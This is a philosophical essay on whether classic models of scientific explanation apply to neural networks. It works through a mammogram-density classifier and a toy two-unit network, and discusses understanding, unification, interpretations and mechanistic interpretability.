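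Woodward and Ross, who distinguish the two senses in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, deny that Woodward's theory or Hempel's is pragmatic in the audience sense. This is good evidence of what Woodward means, but he is not an impartial judge, so it is better to look at the theory itself. Whether a generalisation is invariant under an intervention depends on what would happen if the intervention took place. A ball dropped from 20 metres on Mars would take 3.3 seconds to land whether or not an astronomer finds the answer satisfying, and Newton's laws, unlike Galileo's, give that answer.

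In the same entry, Woodward and Ross use the disputed phrase themselves. They compare the causal claims of Newtonian mechanics with a remark such as "the rock broke the window", and judge the Newtonian claims "deeper or more satisfying from the point of view of explanation". The qualification suggests that they are comparing the claims as explanations, not reporting how readers feel. If "more satisfying" just means that an explanation answers more what-if questions, it adds nothing to "deeper", and the objection that satisfaction depends on the audience no longer applies.

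Erasmus and colleagues are right that an explanation doesn't stop being one because a deeper one exists. Woodward can agree, since he counts Galileo's law as explanatory. But he also requires every explanation to answer at least one what-if question of the right kind. The claim that John Jones avoided pregnancy because he took birth control pills fails this test, however readers react to it. Erasmus and colleagues can still reject the requirement, but they need a different reason. They must also either rule out the claim about the pills in another way or accept it as an explanation.

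Woodward can also be read the other way. "Satisfying" ordinarily describes a reaction, and he could have written only "deeper". Woodward and Ross also report that people usually connect the difference between deep and shallow causal claims with how general and stable the claims are and how well they fit background knowledge, which depends on the person and changes over time. The most serious reason is that interests seem to affect how we compare two explanations when each answers questions the other doesn't. The gardener may prefer her own accurate rule, while a botanist may prefer the broader but less accurate theory of plant growth, and no fact about the plant determines which of them is right.

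This concession to the audience is limited. The gardener and the botanist can agree on what answers the rule and the theory give, and on which are correct, but they disagree about which questions matter most. So we may need to consider the audience's interests to rank some explanations overall, but not to tell whether an explanation answers a given question, or to see that Newton's laws answer more questions about a falling ball than Galileo's do.

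If even this much dependence on people is unacceptable, Erasmus and colleagues' account has the same problem. They write that whether a phenomenon is explainable depends only on how "our background theories and evidence" are related and on the procedures of explanation. They also accept IS explanations, whose standing can change when someone learns a new fact about the case. They could reply that they mean the theories science accepts, not what a particular patient or doctor believes. But Lloyd and Anderson say something very similar in defense of van Fraassen.

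Van Fraassen uses "pragmatic" in both senses. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of his 1980 book, he calls explanatory power a pragmatic virtue because it concerns a theory's usefulness, not its relation to the world. A page later he says "pragmatic" means "person- and context-related". He observes that Newton could decline to say what causes gravity but could not have declined to be consistent. This shows that a good theory can leave some things unexplained, but not that the explanations it does give depend on the audience.

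### What understanding adds

Understanding is a more promising requirement than satisfaction, because people can feel that they understand something and be wrong. Philosophers have mostly defined it by what a person grasps or can do. Relativity's explanation of starlight is a useful example. A ray that passes a body of mass M at a distance b from its centre bends by an angle of about

> α = 4GM/(c²b)

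where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For a ray that just misses the edge of the sun, this is 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree.

Michael Strevens, whose kairetic account came up earlier, holds that a person understands why something happened if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Understanding requires this grasp as well as the explanation. A student who has memorised the formula for an exam, and knows on good authority that it is right, may have no idea how the sun's mass affects the path of the light. In that case she has a correct explanation in her notes but does not understand it.

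Kareem Khalifa thinks of understanding as a kind of knowledge that comes in degrees. To understand why starlight bends near the sun, a student must at least believe that the sun's gravity explains the bending, and this must be at least approximately true. She understands better as she learns more of the correct explanations and how they fit together. Her understanding also depends on how she arrived at her belief. Newton's theory can also be used to predict bending, but only half as much as Einstein's, and a student who has compared both predictions with the measurements understands more than one who has heard only of Einstein's.

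Henk de Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation based on a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it. One sign of intelligibility is that the scientists can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. A physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Her ability to see this depends on her skills and training, so de Regt openly treats understanding as pragmatic in the audience sense. But he distinguishes the skill from the feeling that may accompany it.

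Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski also emphasise ability, and they connect it directly with Woodward's theory. For them, understanding the bending of starlight means being able to infer correctly how it would differ under other conditions. For example, if the sun had twice its mass and the same size, a ray at its edge would bend by 3.5 arcseconds. A person who needs a diagram or a computer to work this out still understands, provided she can use it reliably. On this account, an explanation's depth depends on the number and kind of what-if questions it answers, and a reader's understanding depends on how many and which of those questions she can answer with it.

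Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, builds on de Regt and on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski to argue that research on explaining AI should aim at understanding instead of explanation. He defines a person's understanding of a machine-learning system by her success in using it. One common tool is a surrogate model, a simpler program that approximates a complicated one. A surrogate is never entirely true of the original, but Páez thinks it can provide understanding if it is "true enough". Strevens requires a correct explanation, so he would presumably ask whether the surrogate correctly represents the parts of the original that made a difference to the output. If it doesn't, the user may have learned how to work with the system without learning why it produced that output.

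### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues deny that producing understanding is what makes something an explanation. Strevens and Khalifa may seem to support them, because if understanding always requires an explanation, the explanation apparently comes first and should be able to exist even if no one understands it.

The claim that understanding requires an explanation leaves open whether explanations also require understanding. Two things can each require the other, as a sale and a purchase do. To show that explanations don't require understanding, we need to define an explanation without mentioning understanding, as Hempel did. A valid argument with true premises and a law essential to the derivation meets his conditions even if its author dies without showing it to anyone. But if an explanation is information that contributes to someone's understanding, as *In Terms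 of Explainability* defines it, each requires the other. Erasmus and colleagues need a definition like Hempel's, and they can't argue for it just by pointing out that understanding requires explanation.

We still have good reason to prefer that kind of definition, because when someone fails to understand an explanation of how the sun bends starlight, we want to know whether to teach her more or give her a different account. If she has the formula but can't use it, a course in algebra may be enough, and the formula doesn't need to change. If she instead has a list of how far each star appeared to shift during past eclipses, she may follow every entry and even find the list satisfying, but she can't work out from the list alone what a heavier sun would have done to the light.

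## Do the classic models already explain what a neural network does?

A neural network's computational trace sets out every step by which its weights turn one input into one output. Like the formula for starlight, the trace contains rules that anyone could apply to a different input. It also resembles the list of shifted stars, because it contains millions of numbers that nobody could keep in mind. Erasmus and colleagues argue that descriptions of this kind already explain what networks do, because they can meet the standards of the DN, IS and CM models and of the new mechanist (NM) model that Machamer, Darden and Craver proposed for biology.

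Erasmus and colleagues deny that complexity makes a neural network less explainable. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The added complexity may make the explanation harder to understand, or worse in some other way, but it remains an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues were responding to a common argument about medical AI, which holds that more accurate networks tend to be more complex, that complexity makes a network less explainable, and that doctors cannot judge whether to trust a program that nobody can explain. On this argument, making a program more accurate would make it harder to tell whether it deserves trust. They find this odd, because accuracy should count in a program's favour.

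### A program that grades mammograms

Their main example is a program that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide a tumour on a mammogram. According to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, dense tissue appears as thick white lines and solid white patches, while fatty tissue looks thinner and greyer. Radiologists use four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense) and often group the last two as "dense". They judge by eye and don't always agree.

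The program is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images, with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. Seventeen of the layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The last layer turns the results into a probability for each category. *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, a study led by the radiologist Constance Lehman, reports using 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. The researchers trained the network on 41,479 of these and tested it on another 8,677. The program matched the original radiologist's category for 77 percent of the test images, and for 87 percent when the only choice was between dense and non-dense.

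The figures from the clinic are higher, at 90 and 94 percent, but they measure how often radiologists accepted the program's rating after seeing it. The Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* reports that they accepted 10,149 of 10,763 ratings when the choice was between dense and non-dense. A radiologist who would have chosen differently on a borderline image may well let a reasonable rating stand. In a stricter check, five radiologists rated 500 of the test images without seeing the program's ratings. MIT News reports a kappa score of 0.78 between the program and their consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score was 0.67 on the full test set and 0.85 in the clinic.

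More recent networks perform about as well. *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* (Anant, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger network of the same family classified digital mammograms from another hospital system correctly about 73 percent of the time with four density categories and 92 percent with two.

### What each model would cite

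Erasmus and colleagues use the DN model to explain why the program labelled a particular mammogram "dense". The premises would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the program assigns an image to its most probable category. The label then follows by arithmetic.

They use the IS model to explain something different, the program's high rate of agreement with radiologists. The explanation would treat details of the training procedure as statistical laws and add facts about the training images. If these together make accurate outputs probable, they explain the accuracy.

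A CM explanation would trace the image through the network. Erasmus and colleagues count feeding in the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. The NM explanation has much the same content in different terms. Units and layers are the entities, signalling is an activity, the input and the network's settings are the starting conditions, and the classification is the end state. The explanation could continue down to the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for that unless some feature of the classification depends on them. People who study networks usually take the hardware for granted, much as molecular biologists stop at chemical bonds.

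Erasmus and colleagues call these accounts explanation sketches, Hempel's term for an incomplete explanation that indicates how to fill in the rest. The weights alone would fill thousands of pages in a full deduction for one mammogram. A network with two inputs and two hidden units (the units between input and output) shows what the deduction would look like.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two patches of an image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In this image the first patch is white and the second is black. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero, written "max(0, …)" below.

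> L₁: h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
>
> L₂: h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂)
>
> L₃: score = 1.5h₁ − h₂ − 1
>
> L₄: the label is "dense" if the score is above zero, and otherwise "not dense"
>
> C₁: x₁ = 1
>
> C₂: x₂ = 0
>
> Therefore, the label is "dense"

The first hidden unit gives max(0, 2 − 0) = 2, and the second gives max(0, −1 + 0) = 0. The score is 1.5 × 2 − 0 − 1 = 2, which is above zero, so the label is "dense". If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A ResNet-18 has many more units and a few other kinds of operations, but its outputs follow from its weights and inputs in the same way.

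### Can a longer explanation stop being an explanation?

The argument for the thesis is simplest under the DN model. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. A short explanation uses the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A longer one replaces this law with several others that together imply it, and adds measurements of distance and friction. The ball's movement follows from either set of premises. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the longer version may be much less appealing but is still a DN explanation.

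They are right that extra premises cannot make a valid deduction invalid. But Hempel also required that the conclusion not follow without the law, and an extra premise can make the law unnecessary. This happens in their sketch for the mammogram program, where the output value *c* is both a premise and the classification they want to explain. Anyone given *c* can deduce it without the weights, so the deduction is as empty as the one about Dewey's soap bubbles. The mistake is easy to correct by deducing the value instead of assuming it, as with the score of 2 in the small network. The thesis therefore holds for DN explanations, provided that the added premises are true and don't already contain the conclusion.

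The IS model causes more trouble. Suppose radiologists accept 940 of every 1,000 ratings the program gives. A radiologist is then highly likely to accept its rating of a particular mammogram, and she does. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 images are borderline, and radiologists accept only 144 of those ratings, or 72 percent. If we learn that this mammogram is borderline, we must replace 94 percent with 72 percent under the requirement of maximal specificity, and 72 percent isn't close to 1. By Hempel's standard, we then no longer have the IS explanation we had before we learned this.

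Erasmus and colleagues accept that new facts can lower the probability. They reply that the process of explanation is still inductive, so the result is still an explanation, though a less successful one. This conflicts with their earlier account of the IS model. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene, they say, explains a patient's breast cancer because it makes cancer more probable. If the probability were lower, "this information cannot be used to explain it". They could abandon Hempel's threshold and adopt Salmon's statistical relevance model, which allows even improbable events to be explained, but that model isn't one of their four.

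A better defence is that complexity did not cause the loss. The single fact that the image was borderline lowered the probability, whereas a thousand facts about the weather would have left it unchanged. The thesis is only that complexity doesn't make a phenomenon less explainable, and the example doesn't refute that. But the example does show that "indefeasible" is a misleading name, because an IS explanation can fail when someone learns more.

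Páez objects to the IS sketch for other reasons. Hempel designed the model to explain single events, and an overall rate of agreement isn't a single event. It is also unclear how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. If the law is simply that the program usually gets such images right, it only repeats that the program is reliable. That tells us the program will probably recognise a particular cat, but doesn't explain how it does so.

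These criticisms are fair, but training data can still explain accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of face recognition systems that made far more mistakes with dark-skinned faces than with light-skinned faces. The training images were mostly of light-skinned people, and the gap shrank considerably once developers used more representative images. This comparison explains the gap by showing what difference the data made, as Woodward would want, without needing a statistical law that makes the outcome highly probable.

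Under the CM and NM models, the argument for the thesis is that adding processes, interactions, entities or activities to an account doesn't remove the ones already there. Some critics worry that the parts of a very complex system affect one another so thoroughly that nobody can describe it as a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues answer that this doesn't apply to networks, since we can list every unit and connection. A complete list could still include details that make no difference to the output, like the chalk on the billiard ball, but the CM model had this weakness from the start.

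Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), accepts the thesis for all four models but denies that it holds for a fifth, Kitcher's. Kitcher wants a few patterns of argument to cover many phenomena. A pattern is an argument with blanks and strict instructions for filling them. Prasetya argues that the mammogram program does badly by this standard because it covers only one narrow task and, if every weight is a separate premise, the derivation needs a huge number of premises. Adding premises reduces unification, so in Kitcher's model complexity can make something less explainable.

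Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, just a less impressive one. Kitcher is stricter, as his verdict on John Jones's pills shows. Erasmus and Brunet make a stronger point when they observe that the same ResNet-18 design can sort images into more than 1,000 categories. This suggests a different way of counting patterns. In Newtonian mechanics, nobody counts each planet's mass as a new pattern, because it is a value that fills a blank in an existing one. If we treat weights the same way, the network reuses a few patterns, such as "multiply, add, replace negatives with zero". That sounds like what Kitcher wanted, although it unifies facts about networks, not facts about breasts or tumours.

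### Can anyone state the explanation truthfully?

Páez argues more generally that calling networks explainable is either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If it means the causes or states that produce an output, whether or not anyone can describe them, the claim is trivial, since every output has some source. If it means a true description of that source, he thinks the claim is false, because we cannot always give one.

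Erasmus and colleagues note that if explanations were the causes themselves, as the ontic view holds, every existing network would already be explainable. They reject this trivial kind of explainability because they doubt it is what people who call for explainable AI want. They are concerned with explanations as texts that scientists can write, so they have to show that true texts are available. Páez gives two reasons to doubt that they are.

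One is that nobody can understand how a network's weights relate to the features of its input. The operations are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on the others. Even in the small network, making the second patch white lowers the score by 3.5 if the first patch is white, but by only 3 if it is black. Páez concludes that no single lawlike statement can express how the inputs affect the output. But a DN explanation can use any number of laws, and they can be nonlinear, like the law that relates a pendulum's period to the square root of its length. The difficulty he describes makes the derivation hard to understand, but it doesn't make the derivation false.

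His other reason is that nobody can verify which parameters (the weights and similar adjustable values) the hidden layers use. He bases this on the model identifiability problem, a known result in machine learning. Even an enormous set of training examples may not narrow a network's parameters to a single setting, because different settings can produce exactly the same outputs. In the small network, doubling both weights of the first hidden unit changes its rule to max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂), and its output for our image is now 4. If we also halve the weight on h₁ in the score, from 1.5 to 0.75, its contribution is still 3. The two networks produce the same score for every possible image, so we could not tell which one is in the computer from its inputs and outputs alone.

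However, identifiability concerns what someone can infer about the parameters from data, and we can read a trained network's parameters directly from a file. If the file contains a 2 and not a 4, the derivation given earlier is true of this network and the one with doubled weights is false. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) contrast networks with the usual subjects of natural science because researchers know all the weights, can observe every step exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly. The claim about perfect repetition is slightly too optimistic, because some chips add numbers in a varying order and round the results differently. That could change the label of an image whose score was almost exactly zero, but researchers can record the order and the rounding too.

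The objection is stronger for people who can't see a network's weights. If a company sells a hospital online access to a network but keeps the weights secret, the hospital can't choose between the two derivations, however much it tests the network. But the company could still explain the output, so the hospital's problem is secrecy. Páez goes too far when he says that the true description is forever beyond human reach.

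### Are the weights laws of nature?

Páez's strongest objection concerns laws. Hempel insisted that a law must be general, so a finite list of statements about particular things doesn't qualify. A network's weights seem to be such a list, since each weight is a fact about one connection in one network built for one purpose. If the weights aren't laws, the supposed DN explanation contains no law and fails.

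This is a good objection to the way Erasmus and colleagues divide up their premises, but it may not defeat the explanation itself. The length of Hempel's pendulum is also a particular fact. It belongs among the conditions, and the law is the general formula that relates any length to a period. We can reorganise the small network in the same way:

> Law: a hidden unit with weights u and v and inputs a and b outputs max(0, ua + vb)
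>
> Conditions: the first hidden unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs are 1 and 0
>
> Therefore: the first hidden unit outputs 2

The law now applies to any number of units in any number of networks, and the weights are among the conditions. The calculation of the score needs a similar general rule.

It is less clear whether the general rule counts as a law. If it only defines "hidden unit", it is true by definition and doesn't describe nature. But we can also read it as the claim that whenever a working computer runs such a program, the number it stores for the unit will be max(0, ua + vb). This claim could be false, and it supports conclusions about images that nobody has tried. It depends on more basic laws about how chips behave, but Hempel accepted a similarly narrow law about melting ice, so a defender of the DN model has some reason to accept this one.

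Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, gives a different argument that networks provide no DN explanations. Scientists normally start from a theory that evidence could refute, but a network forms its own function from examples, so he thinks no such theory lies behind its outputs. He may well be right about tissue, since the mammogram program doesn't contain a theory of why some breasts are denser than others, and its weights wouldn't explain that. But what needs explaining here is the program's label, and the claim that these weights and inputs produce a score of 2 is easy to test.

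Páez also notes that the four models explain particular facts, so they would leave a network's overall behaviour unexplained even if they explained every output. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, likewise separates questions about one output from questions about the whole function a network computes, or about how training produced it. A deduction can explain some regularities as well as single outputs. When the second patch is black, for example, the small network's score is 3x₁ − 1, so it labels the image "dense" whenever the brightness of the first patch is above one third. That regularity follows from the same rules as the single label. For a network with 11 million weights, though, nobody knows in advance which regularities are worth deriving.

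### Mathematics or causes?

Causal explanations face a separate objection. A network multiplies and adds numbers, and numbers don't physically act on anything, so Páez regards talk of causes inside a network as mere analogy. One unit transmits a number to another, not a physical quantity, so the number can't be a mark in Salmon's sense. For the same reason, he denies that a network contains any genuine mechanism. He accepts that electrical processes in the computer are causal, but he thinks we have no way to match them with the mathematical operations. Each run of a program may also use different physical parts.

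Buijsman develops the view that networks are mathematical objects. People who build a network want a function that fits their data, and when they ask for an explanation, they usually want to know how that function behaves. A network is also software, and the same software can run on many machines. If one machine has a faulty chip and gives a wrong answer, we say that the machine failed to run the program correctly, not that the program has changed. Buijsman concludes that the program is an abstract object and that, strictly speaking, nothing inside it causes anything. A machine's answers match the program's only if the code has no bugs and the hardware has no faults.

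Buijsman still uses what-if questions. The output depends on the input, and the whole function depends on the training data, so an explanation can describe those dependencies without calling them causal. But mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so if a function assigns 2 to an input, it makes little sense to ask what would follow if it assigned 3. For such cases, Buijsman borrows a proposal for reasoning about impossible situations and ranking them by how similar they are to the actual one. Most questions about a network don't require this, because one can run the network on another input.

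A more familiar difficulty is that equations have no direction of their own, whereas we explain the output by the input and not the reverse. Some tools for explaining AI work backwards, calculating the smallest change to the input that would produce a desired output. Buijsman answers that a program's steps come in order. The computer must have the input before it can calculate the output, and changing the output by hand would not alter the input. This answer is sensible, but it takes the direction from the causal process of a machine running the program. Buijsman acknowledges this and accepts that other mathematical explanations may need some other source of direction.

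Whether the explanation is mathematical or causal seems to depend on what is being explained. "This function assigns a score of 2 to the inputs 1 and 0" is a timeless truth, and arithmetic explains it as far as anything does. "The computer at the hospital labelled this image 'dense' on Monday morning" describes an event. If a memory fault had changed the first weight from 2 to −2 shortly beforehand, the first hidden unit would have given 0, the score would have been −1 and the computer would have displayed "not dense", even though the original function would have been the same. To explain what appeared on the screen, we need to know what was in the memory, so the explanation has to be at least partly about a physical machine.

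Engineers design chips so that particular electrical states represent particular numbers, and they routinely read the values stored in that memory while a program is running. Páez's claim that we cannot match the physical processes with the mathematics therefore seems too strong. Another run may use other parts of the chip, but that matters little because a CM explanation concerns one event. However, a CM explanation in Salmon's sense would have to describe electric charge moving through circuits. Erasmus and colleagues apply his terms directly to units and layers, and at that level critics are right that they are using an analogy.

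The NM model is easier to defend. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying trained systems with the strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene at any point in a network and set a value as precisely as they like. Someone who deliberately changes the 2 to −2 and sees the label change has intervened on the network much as a biologist intervenes on a cell by altering a gene. On Woodward's theory, this shows that the stored weight is a cause of the label, whatever the metaphysical status of software. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use Woodward's theory, since it doesn't depend on physical laws or on processes that carry marks. They had set it aside as pragmatic, although it is probably the best defence of their claim that networks have causal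 explanations.

Some facts about networks seem to have purely mathematical explanations. Buijsman mentions a theorem about fairness. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease. Except in special cases, any test that estimates a person's risk must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are skewed for one sex, it gives a higher average risk to healthy people of one sex than of the other, or it does so for carriers. Developers who want to know why every version of their program has at least one of these faults need the proof, and a record of the computer's circuits would not help them. But the proof cites no law of nature, statistical law, physical process or mechanism, so none of the four models covers it.

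### What the thesis lets in

Erasmus and colleagues expect some readers to object that a few million weights are not an explanation because they give nobody any understanding. They answer that something counts as an explanation if it describes the world accurately in one of the ways the classic models allow. Whether it produces understanding depends partly on who reads it, so if an explanation had to be satisfying, whether the program's output had one could change with the hospital's staff.

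Erasmus and colleagues add that their position can still take the audience into account, because people can choose whichever of the four models suits their purpose without making that purpose part of what an explanation is. Philosophers who include purpose in the definition still need an explanandum, an explanans and some connection between them, so they are adding to the classic structure rather than replacing it. Erasmus and colleagues also think that separating explanation from understanding helps to identify the real problem with complex networks, which is that we already have the explanations and lack only good interpretations of them.

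They admit that a reader may think their thesis comes at "too hefty a price", since it counts many bad or dissatisfying explanations as explanations. They reply that science always works this way. Many explanations that people find good today will turn out to be poor, and researchers will improve on them. Erasmus and Brunet later wrote that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations."

Accepting bad explanations is a small concession if "bad" only means long, dull or hard to follow. A thousand-page proof is still a proof, and the trace of a large network can be an explanation even if nobody reads it to the end. But an explanation can also be bad because it includes an irrelevant fact. Suppose the radiologist on duty was wearing a blue coat. Whenever the radiologist wears a blue coat and the small network receives the inputs 1 and 0, the network gives the label "dense". That generalisation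 has no exceptions, and together with the facts about the coat and the inputs it implies the label. As with the hexed salt, nothing in the DN model clearly excludes this explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues say that irrelevant additions make a DN explanation worse without defeating it, and that nobody needs to worry about magical premises in explanations of networks. But in a network with 11 million weights, some may make no difference to a given label, so an explanation that lists them all may include irrelevant details. In the small network, the second hidden unit, h₂, outputs zero for our image, so the score would be 2 whether the weight on h₂ were 1 or 1,000, yet the trace lists that weight alongside the ones that mattered.

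## What would a deeper explanation of a neural network be?

The weight on h₂ made no difference to the label of that image, but it matters for others. Suppose the second patch had been white instead of black, so that x₂ was 1. The first hidden unit would then give max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 and the second max(0, −1 + 3) = 2. The score would be 1.5 × 1 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, and the label would change to "not dense". The computational trace contains everything we need for this calculation, because it lists the weights and the rule each unit follows. We could calculate the effect of a grey patch or a different weight in the same way.

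The trace therefore looks very deep by Woodward's standard, because it gives exact answers for every possible image and every change to a weight. Hitchcock and Woodward rank one explanation above another if it answers all the same what-if questions at least as accurately and also answers others. No summary of the network could outrank the trace on that basis, as Franklin-Hall's objection about detail would lead us to expect. Yet researchers who have every weight of a network still ask why it behaves as it does.

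### What the trace leaves out

A much shorter account of the small network is that it labels an image "dense" when the first patch is brighter than the second by more than a third of the range from black to white (x₁ − x₂ > 1/3). If every combination of brightnesses is equally likely, this rule matches the network's label for 44 of every 45 images. The rest are images that the network labels "dense" and the rule doesn't.

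The rule leaves out the score and the weights, so we can answer fewer questions with it than with the trace, and we will get some of them wrong. But it makes obvious some facts that few people would notice by reading the weights, such as that brightening both patches by the same amount will rarely change the label. Woodward's reply to Franklin-Hall explains why leaving out detail loses so little here. When the difference in brightness is more than a third, the label is always "dense", whatever the separate values are, and when it is less, the label is "not dense" in 34 cases out of 35.

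The trace implies all of this, since anyone could derive it from the weights with some algebra. So the depth of the trace depends partly on what it means to answer a question. If an explanation answers every question whose answer it implies, no account of how this network turns images into labels could be deeper than the trace. If it must also give a workable way to find the answer, the trace works well for questions about one image and badly for questions about a great many. An image of 100 patches, each with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, and no computer could check a claim about all of them one at a time, however a reader feels about the trace.

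On either reading, the trace leaves other questions unanswered. A radiologist might ask whether the mammogram program would have given the same label if the tissue had been fatty, or if the hospital had used a different scanner. The trace can't answer this because it relates pixels and weights to labels, and doesn't include tissue or scanners. It also doesn't show how the weights would have differed after training on other images, or whether other networks work the same way. The variant described earlier, in which one unit's weights are doubled and a later weight is halved, has a different trace, but the rule about brightness is true of both networks.

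### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues hold that the trace already explains the output, but that people need an interpretation of it. An interpretation consists of a second explanation that is easier to understand and an account of how it relates to the first. They classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation can be total or partial. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the statement to be explained. Suppose an explanation says that a variable *v* is relevant to the classification of breast tissue, but its readers don't know what *v* stands for. Someone who investigates the program and finds that *v* represents tissue that looks white on an X-ray can replace *v* with that description throughout. A partial interpretation keeps the statement to be explained and changes something else. For instance, a mathematician might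 replace a proof that is too long to hold in mind with a shorter one that has the same premises and conclusion.

The distinction between global and local depends on how much is to be explained. Newton's law of gravitation explains the forces between every pair of planets, while a version restricted to the earth explains only the forces between the earth and each of the others. The restricted explanation is local relative to the general one. In the small network, we can restrict ourselves to images like the original, where the second hidden unit gives zero. The score is then

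> 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 1

This formula is exact as long as the second patch is no more than a third as bright as the first. Outside that range, it can be wrong. For two white patches, it gives a score of 0.5 and the label "dense", but the true score is −1.5. It also implies that when the first patch is white, changing the brightness of the second can't change the label, but the label does change once x₂ reaches two thirds.

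Finally, the new explanation can approximate the old one or be isomorphic to it, meaning that it has the same structure in a different form. The rule about the difference in brightness is an approximation. An exact restatement is that the label is "dense" if and only if

> 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ > 1 and 4x₁ − 4.5x₂ > 1

For larger networks, a common approximation is a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that ends in a label. Researchers generate inputs, record the network's outputs and train the tree to match them. A large enough tree can approximate the network to any desired accuracy, but Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that trees which match useful networks tend to be enormous. A smaller tree is easier to follow but less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues accept that accuracy can conflict with understandability, though they deny that it conflicts with explainability.

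Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP approximate a network locally. They fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, using a chosen measure of distance between inputs. For a mammogram, the result might be a map of the pixels that most affected the label.

A counterfactual explanation is simpler still, because it describes one change to the input that would have changed the output. The original image would have been labeled "not dense" if the second patch had been two-thirds white, if the first had been darkened by two thirds, or if the first had been darkened to about 0.67 and the second lightened to about 0.37. Which of these three changes is smallest depends on how we measure size. The last has the shortest straight-line distance but requires slightly more change in total. A developer therefore has to choose a measure, and the audience's needs may reasonably affect the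 choice. A patient, for example, has little use for a statement about a change that could never happen to her.

These operations make an explanation easier to understand, but not necessarily deeper. An isomorphic restatement answers the same questions as the original, a local explanation covers fewer inputs, and an approximation gets some answers wrong. But replacing *v* with "radiologically white tissue" adds a factual claim about what the variable represents. The claim lets us ask what would have happened if there had been less white tissue. It could also be false, since *v* might actually respond to a label that one hospital prints on its films. If interpretation includes discoveries of this kind, the original explanation was missing information that a better presentation of the same facts would not have supplied.

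### Fewer patterns, more phenomena

Kitcher's theory of unification gives another account of what the trace lacks. It favours explanations that cover many phenomena with a few strict patterns of argument. The patterns must be strict because otherwise a bare logical form such as "all A are B, this is A, so this is B" would unify almost everything.

Complexity can improve an explanation by letting it cover more kinds of phenomena, or weaken it by requiring more kinds of premises. How hard the explanation is to understand doesn't matter. The Schrödinger equation of quantum physics takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, but Prasetya says this doesn't affect how well it unifies. He thinks unification captures an objective kind of understanding, which comes from organising beliefs efficiently. If so, a trace could fall short as an explanation regardless of who reads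 it.

Erasmus and Brunet reply that a poorly unified explanation is still an explanation. This reply is hard to assess because unification comes in degrees, and Prasetya concedes that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. He relies on the mammogram program being a clear failure, and he rejects joining all its weights with "and" to count them as a single premise.

That refusal is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to reject treating the weights as values that fill the blanks in a few rules. If we count them that way, Prasetya's main remaining objection is that the program's conclusions concern only labels for breast images.

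He says the program has too many premises unless a smaller set of principles lets us derive its weights. In a sense, such a set exists. The training code, the starting values and the 41,479 training mammograms determine the weights, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. We can also use them to answer questions that the trace can't, such as how the program would have turned out if the images had come from younger women. But the only general way to find out is to train another network. A deeper explanation would include principles that predict the result, at least roughly, without repeating the training.

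### What mechanistic interpretability asks for

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's internal parts, what procedure it follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by four conditions on its explanations:

- They are model-level, so they concern the network and not the software around it, such as a chatbot's search tool.
- They are ontic, meaning here that they refer to real things inside the network. (Craver's ontic view, by contrast, identifies explanations with the things themselves.)
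- They are causal-mechanistic, following a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect.
- They are falsifiable, so they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

The trace appears to meet all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't deny that it explains something, but they hold that we can know a network completely at this level and still not understand it. They borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and what its variables represent, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries out the procedure. Researchers know almost everything about a network's implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the two higher levels, short enough to grasp but detailed enough for someone to turn into a working program.

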